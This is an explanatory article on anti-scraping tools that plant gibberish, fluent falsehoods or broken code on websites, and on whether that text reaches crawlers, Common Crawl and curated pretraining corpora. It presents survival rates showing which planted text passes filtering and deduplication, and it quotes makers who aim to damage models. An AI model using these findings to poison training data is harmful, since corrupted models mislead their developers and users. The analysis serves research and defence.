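# Can nonsense planted on public websites durably corrupt AI models, and why is that hard to verify?

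## What do people plant on their websites, and what is it meant to do?

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns to write from an enormous amount of text, much of it copied from public websites. Some website owners object to the copying, and since early 2025 a number of them have given the copying programs endless pages of nonsense, articles containing false statements, or computer code that looks right but doesn't work. Planted text is any text or code that an owner puts on a website so that these programs will collect it instead of the real content. Some owners only want to keep their own writing out of the training data or make copying it more expensive. Others want to damage the models, and whether they can depends on what happens to a web page between the site and the finished model.

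### From web page to model

A crawler is a program that automatically downloads web pages and follows their links to download more. Collecting content this way is called scraping. Not every AI company's crawler gathers training data. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) distinguishes training crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot, from crawlers that supply AI search engines and those that fetch a page when a user asks about something. Looking up a page to answer a question is called retrieval, and it doesn't change the trained model.

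Many collections of training text start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, rather than from a company's own crawler. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traces three well-known public collections back to it: FineWeb, C4 and DCLM-baseline. Companies don't publish what their commercial crawlers fetch or store, so outsiders also use Common Crawl to see what a crawler collected.

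Raw crawled pages are poor training material because they are full of menus, advertising and repetition. A curation pipeline, a fixed sequence of automatic steps, turns them into a corpus. It typically extracts the main text of each page, identifies the language, applies rules of thumb about quality, and then removes documents that are identical or nearly identical to others (deduplication). Some pipelines add a classifier trained to score pages for quality. These steps discard most raw pages.

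The pages that pass go into pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training. For each token in a text, a unit somewhat shorter than an English word on average, the model predicts what comes next from the text before it. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual token slightly more probable. Nothing in this procedure checks whether a sentence is true. A planted page affects the model in the same way as any other page, but it is one of a great many. Just two of the periodic crawls behind FineWeb contributed more than 443 million documents.

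After pretraining, a model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Fine-tuning makes it a useful one by training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of material, such as example conversations or ratings of its answers. Planted text from the open web mostly enters during pretraining, so whatever the model learns from it has to survive fine-tuning to affect the finished assistant.

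### Why owners say robots.txt fails them

The traditional way to turn a crawler away is robots.txt, a file that lists which crawlers may visit which parts of a site. The convention dates from 1994, and compliance is voluntary. The formal standard, *RFC 9309*, describes rules that crawlers "are requested to honor" and states that they "are not a form of access authorization".

Website owners complain that crawlers disregard the requests in their robots.txt files. According to 404 Media's *Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots* (January 2025), different companies use different crawlers, the crawlers' names change often, and some companies ignore the file or find ways around it. Owners also complain about the volume of traffic. Anthropic's crawler hit the repair company iFixit's site more than a million times in one day. Blocking crawlers is difficult too. Marcus Butler,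 who wrote a tool called Quixotic, said in a reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *AI Data Poisoning* (2025) that blocked bots come back under the name of an ordinary browser, and that many spread their visits over so many internet addresses that each address sends only one or two requests.

Owners also get less in return for allowing crawlers than they used to. *terms.txt* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center study that followed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. Users clicked on an ordinary result in 8 percent of visits to Google search pages with an AI-written summary, compared with 15 percent of visits to pages without one. Pew does not claim that the summaries caused the difference, but owners who tolerated crawlers because they brought visitors might now reconsider.

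Studies generally find that AI companies' crawlers comply with robots.txt better than the complaints suggest. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* cites earlier work in which crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl respected robots.txt. The research survey in *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) reports broadly similar findings for the major crawlers and attributes some apparent violations to spoofing, in which someone else's program uses a known crawler's name. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) found that compliance varied widely between bots and was lower for stricter rules.

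Both sides may well be right. A crawler that poses as a browser is hard to trace to the company that runs it, while traffic from an impostor calling itself GPTBot gets attributed to OpenAI. A site owner whose server is overloaded has little reason to care which kind of crawler is responsible. *terms.txt* identifies the underlying problem, which is that robots.txt can only state an owner's preferences, when owners need something closer to a licence. The makers of the tools described below wanted them to work without the crawler's cooperation.

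### Three kinds of planted text

Suppose the real page is about lighthouses. Here is one invented line of each kind of text that a crawler might receive instead.

- Random words: "Gravel eleven beneath saxophone the politely harbour weigh until orange."
- Markov text: "The keeper climbed the stairs to the lamp had gone out with the tide was too high for the boats."
- Fluent falsehood: "Keepers leave the wick long, because a long wick burns with less smoke."

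A program produces Markov text by reading a sample of real writing and recording which words follow each short run of words. It then chooses each new word from those recorded after the few words it has just written. Any few neighbouring words in the lighthouse example could come from a real sentence, but the whole passage means nothing. In a list of random words, even neighbouring words don't fit together. Both are gibberish, meaning planted text that makes no sense.

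The line about the wick is meaningful but false, since a long wick smokes more. Similarly, a function named "largest" that returns the smallest number in a list will run without an error message. Someone who knows lamps or reads code would catch these mistakes, but they don't show up in a quick check of the grammar.

### What the tools serve

Nepenthes, released in January 2025, is a tarpit, a section of a website that generates endless linked pages to occupy crawlers. According to the project's description, reproduced by OSnews, each page has dozens of links that all lead back into the tarpit. A given address always returns the same page, so the pages look like ordinary stored files, and the server deliberately responds slowly. The site owner can also fill the pages with Markov text generated from a sample they supply. One Nepenthes page that Zhang and colleagues recovered contains the phrase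 "the Red Sox against the Dutch".

Owners can combine the maze with robots.txt. *Nepenthes tarpit* (2025) describes a site that forbids all crawlers in that file, so that the maze traps only those that ignore it. The trick is older than language models. One OSnews reader remembered a 1990s script, "webpoison", that generated endless bogus pages to trap bots that harvested email addresses for spammers.

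Iocaine also dates from January 2025. Bressers (2026) interviewed its developer, Gergely Nagy, in *Iocaine poisons bots with Gergely Nagy*. Nepenthes relies on a crawler following a link into the maze, while iocaine works with a reverse proxy, a server that sits in front of the website and controls what each visitor gets. Suspected AI crawlers receive garbage and everyone else receives the normal page. According to its first public description, iocaine does not try to slow anyone down and is "purely about generating garbage". The iocaine samples that Zhang and colleagues generated were strings of words, titles and links with no article body, closer to random words than to Markov text. Butler's Quixotic saves computation by running a Markov generator over the owner's own pages only once, when the site goes up, and then serving the scrambled copies as ordinary files.

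Poison Fountain serves fluent text and code that contain errors. Zhang and colleagues date its release to December 2025, and the technology site The Register reported on it in January 2026. The developer runs a central web service that writes new material for every request, and website owners forward their crawler traffic to it. Of 50 text documents that Zhang and colleagues sampled, 41 imitated technical documentation and 7 read as news. One of the news items covers a baseball game involving the "Fort Worth Astros", a team that does not exist. Another document mentions version 3.20 of the programming language Python, which does not exist either.

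The same team had three annotators check 322 Poison Fountain documents for false facts, broken logic, and calls to software functions that do not exist or do not work that way. With very high agreement, the annotators found at least one such defect in 68 percent of the documents and none in the rest. Some of the defects were small scrambles of word order in otherwise sound prose, which are closer to gibberish than to false claims.

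Miasma, released in March 2026, adds a tarpit to Poison Fountain. It fetches Poison Fountain's text and puts it in a web page whose links lead back to Miasma. The result, according to Miasma's documentation, is "an endless, self-referential source of slop".

ShieldFont, which came to wide notice in July 2026, alters the source code of the real article. The Brazilian studio Seneda & Abrucio made it with the Danish type foundry Playtype. People see the letters that a browser draws, while most mass scrapers collect the source code. ShieldFont puts decoy words in the code, and the font draws each one as the correct word. In an example from Fstoppers' *A New Font Reads Normally to You but Feeds AI Scrapers Nonsense*, the reader sees a knight riding his horse into battle, while the scraper collects a knight riding his engine. TechSpot's *This free font can trick AI scrapers into swallowing gibberish*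 (2026) explains that about a quarter of the words change, each replaced by another of the same grammatical type. The resulting text is mostly fluent but false rather than gibberish, although blind swaps can come close to nonsense, as with the knight's engine. In the studio's own tests, 55.8 percent of the altered passages no longer made the original factual claim, so the claim survived in many of the others.

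Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites, plants milder text. Its *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (March 2025) introduced AI Labyrinth, which uses hidden links to lead suspected scrapers into a network of AI-written pages. The pages contain real scientific facts unrelated to the site, because Cloudflare did not want to spread misinformation. The maze is also meant to detect bots. Cloudflare reasons that no human would go four links deep into such material, so a visitor who does is almost certainly a bot.

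### Four aims

The makers have different goals, although people tend to call all of this "poisoning". The goal matters because success would look different for each one.

The most modest aim is to keep a site's real content from crawlers. In its "defensive" use, Nepenthes floods a site with so many false addresses that a crawler probably never reaches the real ones. Iocaine and ShieldFont withhold the content more directly, by giving the crawler a decoy instead.

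Other makers want to waste scrapers' resources. Aaron B, the pseudonymous creator of Nepenthes, told 404 Media that trapped crawlers "are still consuming resources, spinning around doing nothing helpful". Cloudflare likewise wants scrapers to waste time and computing power. Wasting a scraper's resources and withholding the original article from it don't depend on changing the model. Even if an AI company discards every planted page the day after collecting it, its crawler has still spent the time and failed to collect the original article.

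Deterrence is meant to influence the decisions of AI companies. ShieldFont's founders told Creative Bloq in *Type designers have created a free font that "poisons" AI* that they want a web "where taking content without asking is no longer consequence-free". A current description of iocaine has a similar aim on a larger scale: "If we all do it, they won't have anything to crawl." According to an overview by United Nations University, this might lead AI companies to ask permission or pay. For this to work, the companies have to believe that scraping carries a risk, and that belief could deter them even if the risk were small.

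The most ambitious aim is to damage the model. Poison Fountain's website says "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". Futurism, summarising The Register's report, quotes a member of the project who calls it a weapon and considers regulation insufficient because the technology has already spread around the world. The Register's source also claimed that the members work for major American AI companies. Nepenthes also has an "offensive" use, for owners who "just want to see these AI models burn". According to its description, the hope is that Markov text will speed up model collapse, the decline in quality that can follow when models train on machine-made text. ShieldFont's makers, by contrast, write of their altered text that "we do not claim it damages the model that trains on it".

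Zhang and colleagues class tarpits as attacks on availability, because they use up the crawler's time, and Poison Fountain as an attack on integrity, because it is meant to spoil what the model learns. These categories fit how the tools work, but the makers' aims don't always fit them so neatly, as Nepenthes shows. Interest in poisoning text is also rarer than the publicity suggests. The same researchers identified 3,312 actions against AI in Reddit posts. Of these, 151 involved data poisoning, and 59 of those came from the forum that Poison Fountain's developer created. Disguising images so that image models cannot learn from them was far more popular.

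These aims can conflict. Cloudflare wants its trap to go unnoticed, because people who notice it will change how they scrape. But a trap meant as a deterrent works only if people notice it. Attempts to damage models face a similar conflict. As another OSnews reader pointed out, realistic fake text is harder to detect, but the better the text, the less harm it can do in training. Planting fluent but false text is an attempt to avoid this trade-off, because the writing stays good and only the claims are wrong.

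### What would count as durable corruption

Durable corruption is a change for the worse in a model's behaviour that comes from training on planted text and persists through later training. If training on a Poison Fountain page led a finished model to state, without looking anything up, that the Fort Worth Astros play baseball, that would be a very small case. If training on thousands of such pages made a model write noticeably buggier code, that would be a serious one. A chatbot that finds the baseball story through a live web search and repeats it doesn't count, because the error is on the web page and not in the model.

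Four things have to happen for planted text to have this effect.

1. A training crawler, or an archive that AI companies draw on, has to collect the text. A page that no such crawler visits is harmless to models, however poisonous its contents.
2. The curation pipeline has to keep it. Here the three kinds of planted text part company, because a filter that catches random words may pass a well-written lie.
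3. The model has to learn something harmful from it. Presence in the corpus does not guarantee this: the text competes with everything else the model reads, and much of that may contradict it.
4. Later training must not undo the lesson. That includes the rest of pretraining as well as fine-tuning, which developers use to correct a model's behaviour whatever the source of the fault.

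## Do AI crawlers collect planted text?

AI companies' crawlers download planted text, and in enormous amounts if a website lets them. The clearest evidence comes from a site that exists only to attract them. Silvers (2026) described it in *Feeding the Crawlers* at a July meeting in Vienna of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards.

### A website that never runs out

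Silvers invented a company called ACPWB and gave it a text-heavy website with a simple structure. The site has a valid robots.txt file, responds quickly, and doesn't block or slow AI crawlers. Its largest part is an "archive" with tens of billions of possible addresses. The server creates each page only when a visitor requests its address. It feeds the address into a random number generator, which picks pieces from lists of ready-made text, so the same address always produces the same page. One crawler downloaded a page about talent acquisition strategy that supposedly dated from December 1988.

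The site served about 1 billion requests for 969,160,516 different addresses, so the crawlers rarely went back to a page they had already taken. According to Silvers's slides, this took five months, but the session programme from the IRTF (2026), the IETF's research counterpart, puts the launch in late March, only about four months before the talk. At the peak, the server handled about 1,500 requests per second.

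| Crawler | Requests | Requests for robots.txt |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 247.6 million | 91 |
| OpenAI GPTBot | 150.7 million | 5 |
| Tencent | 97.1 million | 836 |
| Anthropic ClaudeBot | 63.1 million | 244,916 |
| SemrushBot | 45.7 million | 1,043,673 |
| Amazonbot | 41.6 million | 137 |
| Meta ExternalAgent | 32.6 million | 1 |
| Applebot | 29.7 million | 15,069 |
| Googlebot (mobile) | 5.5 million | 1 |

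Nearly all of OpenAI's traffic came under the name of its training crawler. OpenAI's search crawler made only 170,080 requests, and the one that fetches pages for ChatGPT made 9,274. The robots.txt column doesn't measure whether crawlers obey restrictions, because the site allowed crawlers.

GPTBot had already done something similar in 2024. John Levine, who wrote *The Internet for Dummies*, had created billions of linked one-page websites containing little more than first names. According to 404 Media's *OpenAI Training Bot Crawls 'World's Lamest Content Farm' 3 Million Times*, GPTBot made more than 3 million requests to them in one day. Of these, 1.8 million were for robots.txt, presumably because the crawler treated every page as a new website with its own rules.

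### Who the visitors were

A website usually recognises a crawler by its user agent, a line of text the visiting program sends to identify itself. Cloudflare's *From Googlebot to GPTBot* (2025) counts AI crawlers this way. Silvers doesn't describe any other check on the visitors identified as GPTBot or ClaudeBot. Some of that traffic could have come from impostors, but it is hard to see why anyone would download 151 million pages of filler under OpenAI's name.

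The Qwen figure is the largest in the table, but its attribution is the least certain. Qwen is Alibaba's family of AI models, and the traffic that Silvers attributes to it didn't use that name. The requests were labeled as coming from a Chrome browser on an Android phone, with a false indication that the visitor had followed a link from Google. They surged every hour, exactly on the hour. Silvers's slides show one of the internet addresses involved but don't explain what ties the traffic to Alibaba.

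Websites may get better ways to identify crawlers. A draft at the IETF would give crawler operators a standard format for publishing the internet addresses they use, so a website could check whether a visitor calling itself GPTBot really comes from OpenAI. Another IETF group is working on cryptographic proof of identity, according to Common Crawl's *Notes from HTTP Workshop Basel and IETF 126 Vienna* (2026). Both would expose crawlers that falsely use another operator's name, but neither would reveal who runs a crawler that poses as an ordinary browser.

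### What a server log cannot show

Even if every crawler were identified correctly, Silvers's numbers would only count downloads. A server log records when a request arrived, which page it was for, where it came from, what name the visitor gave and how much data the server sent back. It doesn't show whether the crawler's operator then stored the page or discarded it, perhaps because it resembled thousands of others.

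The log doesn't show why a crawler requested a page, either. SemrushBot, which made 46 million requests to ACPWB, belongs to a search-marketing company. A training crawler's name is a better clue, but OpenAI, as quoted by 404 Media, says only that GPTBot "may potentially be used to improve future models". Levine joked that everyone now knew what OpenAI was using to train GPT-5, but no website's log can establish that, because it doesn't record whether a page is later used in training.

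### What Common Crawl stored

Unlike a server log, Common Crawl's public archive shows which pages a crawler kept. Zhang and colleagues searched Reddit posts and comments for public addresses where people said they were serving generated text to crawlers. They narrowed 173 candidates to eight, which they call endpoints. They then looked up each endpoint in Common Crawl's index, downloaded the archived pages and counted only those that contained a tool's output.

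Three of the eight had such pages. Across the six monthly crawls from January to June 2026, Common Crawl captured pages from them 704 times and stored 564 distinct documents:

- The Nepenthes maze accounted for 511 captures and 495 distinct documents.
- A blogger's home-made Markov tarpit accounted for 179 captures but only 55 distinct documents, because it serves the same few pages under many addresses. One page appeared under 13 of them.
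- Poison Fountain's central service accounted for 14 captures, all different.

The other five sites yielded no planted text. One blocked AI crawlers. Another assembled its text in the visitor's browser, so Common Crawl stored the page without the text. A third returned only "too many requests" messages, and a fourth served ordinary blog posts. The fifth was a Poison Fountain installation run by someone other than its developer, and Common Crawl had no record of it.

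The team also checked the documentation site for iocaine and the server that hosts its code. Both belong to the tool's developer, and no Reddit post had disclosed them. They had contributed 4,353 distinct documents of generated text to the archive, nearly eight times as many as the three disclosed endpoints together. The total therefore depends heavily on which sites researchers know to check. Searching the archive for telltale phrases wouldn't solve this, at least for Poison Fountain, because none of the defects the researchers confirmed by hand appeared twice among the 2,000 documents they collected from it.

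These numbers show that planted text gets into the archive, and one Nepenthes page captured in 2025 went from there into FineWeb. The numbers are weaker evidence for text planted by ordinary website owners, because the tools' developers run all three of the endpoints that Common Crawl captured, and a developer's own site probably attracts more links than a typical blog that installs the same software.

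If an owner uses robots.txt to forbid all crawlers, so as to trap only the ones that disobey, the planted text should never reach Common Crawl, whose crawler respects the file, or the training collections that people build from it. The text can then reach a model only through a crawler that ignores the rules. The Nepenthes site, by contrast, excludes only its download folders, which leaves the maze open, and Poison Fountain answers even a request for robots.txt with generated text.

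### How a crawler chooses pages and when it stops

Common Crawl took hundreds of pages from the Nepenthes maze in six months, while GPTBot took 151 million from ACPWB in about four months. The sites differ, but so do the crawlers' rules for choosing what to download.

A crawler adds each new link it finds to a queue. On an ordinary website, the queue eventually empties because the remaining links lead to pages the crawler already has. Zhang and colleagues tested a tarpit by running iocaine on their own machine, alongside a normal website with the same page size and number of links per page. Their crawler finished the normal site after 395 requests. On the iocaine site, each request removed one address from the queue and added an average of 4.37 new ones, so the queue kept growing. When the researchers stopped the crawl at 1,500 requests, 5,053 addresses were still in the queue.

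A tarpit never ends a crawl, so the crawler needs its own limits. The simplest is a time limit. Archive-It, a web archiving service, stops its crawls after a maximum time and advises users to look for sites with an unusually long queue, which is a sign of a trap. Crawlers can also limit file size. Common Crawl cuts off each file at 5 MiB because some addresses, such as radio streams, never stop sending data.

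A more selective method is to limit how many pages a crawler collects from each website. *Unsupervised Domain Ranking in Large-Scale Web Crawls* describes a research crawler, IRLbot, that sets each domain's limit according to its reputation. Common Crawl works in a similar way, as its engineer Sebastian Nagel explained on the project's mailing list in reply to Thrush (2022), in *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project*.

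Common Crawl keeps a large database of addresses and limits how many each website can have in it. Before each crawl, it scores every address. The score starts from the page's rank and rises with each day since the last download, with a larger bonus if the page is new to the crawler. It falls with each day since the crawler last found a link to the page, and falls further if the page was missing last time. Common Crawl drops addresses that score below a threshold, then fills each website's places in that crawl with the highest-scoring addresses that remain and skips the others.

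The limit on addresses in the database depends on the website's harmonic centrality, a measure of how close it is to the rest of the web. In the formula that Common Crawl gives, a site's score is

H(v) = the sum of 1/d(v,u) over all other sites u,

where d(v,u) is the number of links on the shortest path between the two sites. A site one link away adds 1 to the score, a site two links away adds 1/2, and a site three links away adds 1/3. Common Crawl considers this harder to manipulate than PageRank, a well-known alternative, which people can inflate by creating many spam pages that link to one another. A tarpit consists of exactly such pages. But its internal links do nothing for its domain's rank, since the ranking looks at links between domains, so a maze with a billion pages gets no larger a budget than the domain would have had anyway.

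Nagel didn't say how large the budgets are, but in the thread *CommonCrawl code* (2017) he gave a limit of 50 to 100 pages per host for a small additional crawl that year. The Nepenthes maze averaged about 85 captures per monthly crawl in 2026. That would fit a tight limit, although the 2017 figure may no longer apply.

Silvers has a theory about why crawlers took so much from ACPWB. Its archive is spread over many subdomains, one for each supposed year, and many bots may treat each subdomain as a separate website with its own limit on requests. The companies that sent the crawlers don't publish their limits. On Silvers's list, 16 of these subdomains each received between 9 and 10.5 million requests. Equal limits would produce such similar counts, but so would linking to every year equally often. Levine's farm gives the theory some support, since it too presented itself as a great many tiny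 websites.

### Did OpenAI's crawler escape Nepenthes?

A crawler can also try to recognise a trap. Levine told 404 Media that his pages all look alike and share one internet address and one security certificate. Google seemed to act on these clues, since he said its crawler visits about once a day. GPTBot stopped only after Levine had complained on a mailing list for network operators.

The crawler behind ClueWeb09, a 2009 research collection of a billion pages, discarded every link that appeared to lead to a page generated on request. This rule would probably miss newer traps such as Nepenthes, whose pages look like stored files, and it would also exclude a large part of the real web.

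Nepenthes's creator, Aaron B, said in Ars Technica's *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers* (2025) that the tool could trap all the major crawlers and that only OpenAI's had escaped. United Nations University later repeated the story and suggested that advanced crawlers may develop countermeasures. Aaron is the only source for the claim, and he was describing visits to a tool released that same month. OpenAI didn't confirm it, but a spokesperson told Ars Technica that the company knew of efforts to disrupt crawlers and designs its systems "to be resilient".

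It isn't clear what "escaped" means, either, because a website can observe only that the requests stopped. The crawler may have detected the maze, but it may also have reached its limit for the site or stopped because the server was slow. Reports from iocaine users are just as hard to interpret. Its developer told Ars Technica that the tool had eliminated about 94 percent of the bot traffic to his site, while another user complains on vulpinecitrus.info that scrapers "keep happily feeding on garbage" and come back for more.

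If OpenAI had a general defence against endless websites in January 2025, it failed badly on ACPWB a year later. A narrower explanation that fits both cases is that the crawler abandons slow servers. It would then leave Nepenthes but stay on ACPWB, which answers in about ten milliseconds, until its crawl budget ran out.

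## How much planted text survives filtering and deduplication?

Public curation pipelines remove nearly all lists of random words and usually most Markov text. Between almost none and about half of fluent falsehoods survive, depending on the pipeline. Faulty code survives almost as often as real code. Zhang and colleagues counted 11 Reddit threads asserting that text from these poisoning tools gets past the filters and 16 expecting the filters to remove it, and both groups are partly right.

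Most of these results come from an experiment that the same researchers published in November 2026. They collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain and sorted them into 968 text documents and 1,003 code documents, leaving out 29 that were mixed or unreadable. They generated 4,000 pages with Nepenthes's own Markov generator, half based on old books and half on web text, and collected 2,000 more from a copy of iocaine running on their own machine. They ran everything through rebuilt versions of four public pipelines. Three are the web-text pipelines behind FineWeb, C4 and DCLM-baseline, and the fourth prepares source code for StarCoder2, a model that writes programs.

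Pipelines also discard most real pages, so the survival rate of planted documents (the share a pipeline keeps) means little without a comparison. For that comparison, the team tested 1,904 unfiltered records from Common Crawl and 2,000 unfiltered files from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They also tested 2,000 pieces of real technical documentation of similar length, because most Poison Fountain text imitates such documentation.

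In their hand check of Poison Fountain's output, 109 of 164 code samples (66.5 percent) and 110 of 158 text samples (69.6 percent) had defects. Broken logic was the most common defect in the text, and in the code it was about as common as the misuse of real functions. One program has two branches swapped, so it writes an empty value when it has data and tries to write the data when it has none. Its syntax is correct, and every command it uses exists.

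### Text extraction

The pipeline first separates a page's text from its menus and layout instructions, and extraction programs differ in how much they keep. *FLUX* (2026) reports that Resiliparse extracted 279 billion tokens from 10,000 Common Crawl files, while Trafilatura, which is stricter about what counts as main text, extracted 137 billion from the same files. FineWeb uses Trafilatura. DCLM-baseline uses Resiliparse because, according to *DataComp-LM* (2024), it runs eight times faster and the resulting models perform about equally well.

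The choice of extraction method matters a lot for iocaine, whose pages have no article body. Trafilatura found no main text on 1,999 of the 2,000 pages, so FineWeb's pipeline dropped them before any filter checked the text. Resiliparse and the C4 pipeline, which uses the whole page, both kept the link text. Nepenthes pages contain proper paragraphs, and all three methods kept similar amounts of that text.

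Extraction doesn't help against ShieldFont, because its decoy words are part of the text that the program extracts.

### Language identification

A pipeline for English text next runs a small classifier that estimates the probability that a page is in English. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes a cut-off of 0.65. About 40 percent of crawled documents reach it, according to *FineWeb2* (2025).

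Markov text based on English writing easily passes language checks because it consists of ordinary English phrases. In the DCLM-baseline pipeline, 99.6 percent of Nepenthes pages passed the language check, compared with 24.3 percent of the raw crawl. False statements in fluent English would pass it too. But the check removed 93.9 percent of iocaine's pages, which consist of random words.

### Rules of thumb

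Rule-based filters check simple features of a page. FineWeb borrows rules from Gopher, an earlier language model, to check a page's word count, proportion of symbols, repetition, and use of very common words such as "the" and "of". It also borrows rules from C4, which drops pages that contain "lorem ipsum", the mock Latin that designers use as placeholder text, or a curly bracket, which usually indicates code.

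Penedo and colleagues found further rules by experiment. They calculated more than 50 statistics for a better and a worse collection of web pages, and derived 16 candidate filters from the statistics that differed most. They then trained small models on the filtered text and kept three filters that improved the models' test scores. These filters concern the length, endings and repetition of lines. Because this process selects filters that improve models on average, it can keep a filter that has nothing to do with whether a page makes sense.

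The Gopher quality rules accepted 36.3 percent of iocaine's output, compared with 98.3 percent of real web text. They accepted nearly all Nepenthes pages, because a Markov generator that copies real prose also copies its mix of word lengths and symbols. FineWeb's own rules and C4's line-level rules then removed most of those pages.

A single Gopher rule, aimed at pages crowded with numbers and symbols, accounted for 97.2 percent of the removals from Poison Fountain's text. The same rule removed an even larger share of the real technical documentation. It filters by writing style, so it can't distinguish planted text from a correct manual written in the same style.

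A filter based on perplexity would do better against Markov text. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and Markov text scores high because its sentences keep changing direction. Only about 1 percent of Nepenthes pages passed such a filter once the researchers had extracted the text from the page code. But none of the four pipelines uses one, and it wouldn't help against fluent falsehoods. Poison Fountain's text had a median perplexity of 31, lower than the 42 for FineWeb's real web pages.

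### Deduplication, with a worked example

*Olmo 3* (2025), which documents an open language model and its training data, reports that 67 percent of the web documents left after filtering were exact copies of others. Exact copies are easy to find. To find pages that are nearly the same, many pipelines use MinHash, which estimates how many short word sequences two pages share.

FineWeb uses sequences of five words. Here are two very short pages:

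- Page A: the keeper lit the lamp at dusk and put it out at dawn
- Page B: the keeper lit the lamp at dusk and put it out at sunrise

Each page has 13 words and therefore nine five-word sequences, starting with "the keeper lit the lamp". Eight of the sequences appear on both pages. Page A also has "put it out at dawn", and page B has "put it out at sunrise". The similarity J is the number of shared sequences divided by the number of different sequences on the two pages together:

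J = 8 / (8 + 1 + 1) = 0.8

Now suppose page B ends with "dawn" like page A but has "nightfall" instead of "dusk". This word is in the middle, so it belongs to five of the nine sequences. Only four still match, and J falls to 4 / (4 + 5 + 5), or about 0.29. Changing one word lowers J less on longer pages. In the middle of a 500-word page, it leaves J at 0.98.

Comparing billions of pages this way would take far too long, so MinHash reduces each page to a short fingerprint. A hash function turns every sequence into an effectively random number, and the program keeps only the smallest number from each page. The smallest number across both pages is equally likely to come from any of their sequences. If it comes from a shared sequence, both pages have the same minimum. The probability that their minimums match is therefore J.

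FineWeb does this with 112 different hash functions and divides the results into 14 groups of eight. It treats two pages as duplicates if all eight numbers match in at least one group. The probability of this is

P = 1 − (1 − J^8)^14

which comes to 92 percent for the first pair of pages, where J is 0.8. It is 77 percent when J is 0.75, 5 percent when J is 0.5, and less than 0.1 percent for the pair with "nightfall". FineWeb keeps one randomly chosen page from each cluster of duplicates.

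Deduplication works well against mazes that reuse their text, such as the blogger's home-made tarpit in Common Crawl. It removes most of that tarpit's 179 captures, but only 16 of the 525 captures from Nepenthes and Poison Fountain, which keep generating new text.

Mazes built from templates are probably vulnerable to deduplication too. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) found MinHash especially good at catching documents that differ only in a few details. ACPWB, the invented company whose website served GPTBot 151 million pages, assembles its pages from lists of ready-made text. If OpenAI deduplicates in a similar way, it may have reduced a large share of those pages to far fewer documents.

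Deduplication can increase the proportion of planted text in a collection if each planted page has new text. The process behind *Olmo 3* removed about 75 percent of the remaining web documents as duplicates. If such a step removed three-quarters of the real pages but none of the planted ones, the planted pages' share of the collection would grow about fourfold.

Penedo and colleagues found that deduplication can discard good text and keep ordinary web junk. They first removed duplicates across all 96 crawls at once, which eliminated about 90 percent of the filtered text from one 2013 crawl. A model trained on the remaining 10 percent did worse than one trained on the text they had removed. When they inspected the remaining text, they found that it contained more advertisements and "incoherent lists of keywords". Good pages often reappear in later crawls or on other sites, so they are more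 likely to be removed than a random list of keywords, which may well be unique. The team then chose to deduplicate each crawl separately.

### Learned quality classifiers

Some pipelines end with a classifier trained on examples to recognize good pages. According to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), the classifier for DCLM-baseline learned to distinguish random web pages from two collections of good answers: artificial examples of an assistant following instructions, and highly rated answers from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Its score therefore measures how closely a page resembles helpful answers to questions.

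To build FineWeb-Edu, an educational subset of FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues had a large language model grade 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for their value in teaching schoolchildren. They then trained a smaller classifier to predict those grades and kept the pages it scored at 3 or higher.

Planted text can score higher than ordinary web pages on both the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers. When Zhang and colleagues applied the DCLM classifier directly, without the earlier filtering steps, 42.6 percent of Poison Fountain's text and 89.7 percent of iocaine's word lists scored above the threshold for keeping a page, compared with 11.2 percent of real English pages from the raw crawl. In the actual pipeline, the language check and the Gopher rules remove all the iocaine pages before they reach the classifier. The FineWeb-Edu classifier gave Poison Fountain's text slightly higher scores than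 ordinary FineWeb pages, 1.21 compared with 1.14, though both are far below the cut-off of 3.

These classifiers can catch some gibberish. The DCLM classifier rejected every page of one set of Markov text based on nineteenth-century scientific prose. But it classifies unfamiliar material poorly, and its results on one kind of nonsense do little to predict its results on another.

### Survival from start to finish

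The table shows the share of documents that Zhang and colleagues found at the end of each text pipeline.

| Documents | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes, based on books | 5.6% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Nepenthes, based on web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Raw Common Crawl | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
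| Pages already in FineWeb | 84.8% | 79.6% | 1.2% |

Of the raw crawl pages that pass the language check, 33.2 percent survive FineWeb's filters and 46.8 percent survive C4's. Compared with these English pages, FineWeb's filters reduce Poison Fountain's share, and C4's barely change it. Nepenthes pages survive much less often than real English pages under both. Poison Fountain's text survives both sets of filters more often than the raw crawl as a whole, but that comparison is misleading because only 28.1 percent of the crawl is in English.

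The 0.1 percent survival rate in the DCLM column shows that the pipeline is very strict, not that it singles out planted text. It also rejects nearly all real documentation and nearly all of the pages that FineWeb had already selected.

None of the pipelines seems to remove documents for being wrong. FineWeb's pipeline kept 27 of the 158 text documents that the annotators had checked, and 23 of those 27 were defective. That is a higher proportion than before filtering, but with so few documents the difference could be due to chance.

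### Code passes almost untouched

The results for code are clearer. StarCoder2's pipeline kept 93.6 percent of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0 percent of the raw GitHub files. Of the code samples the annotators checked, 66.5 percent were defective before filtering and 65.2 percent afterwards.

The pipeline checks for near-duplicates, automatically generated files, very long lines and files with too few letters and digits. None of these problems is unusually common in Poison Fountain's code. Its syntax is valid in 99.7 percent of cases, and its import statements, which load code from elsewhere, refer to nonexistent code less often than those in The Stack, a public collection of human-written code.

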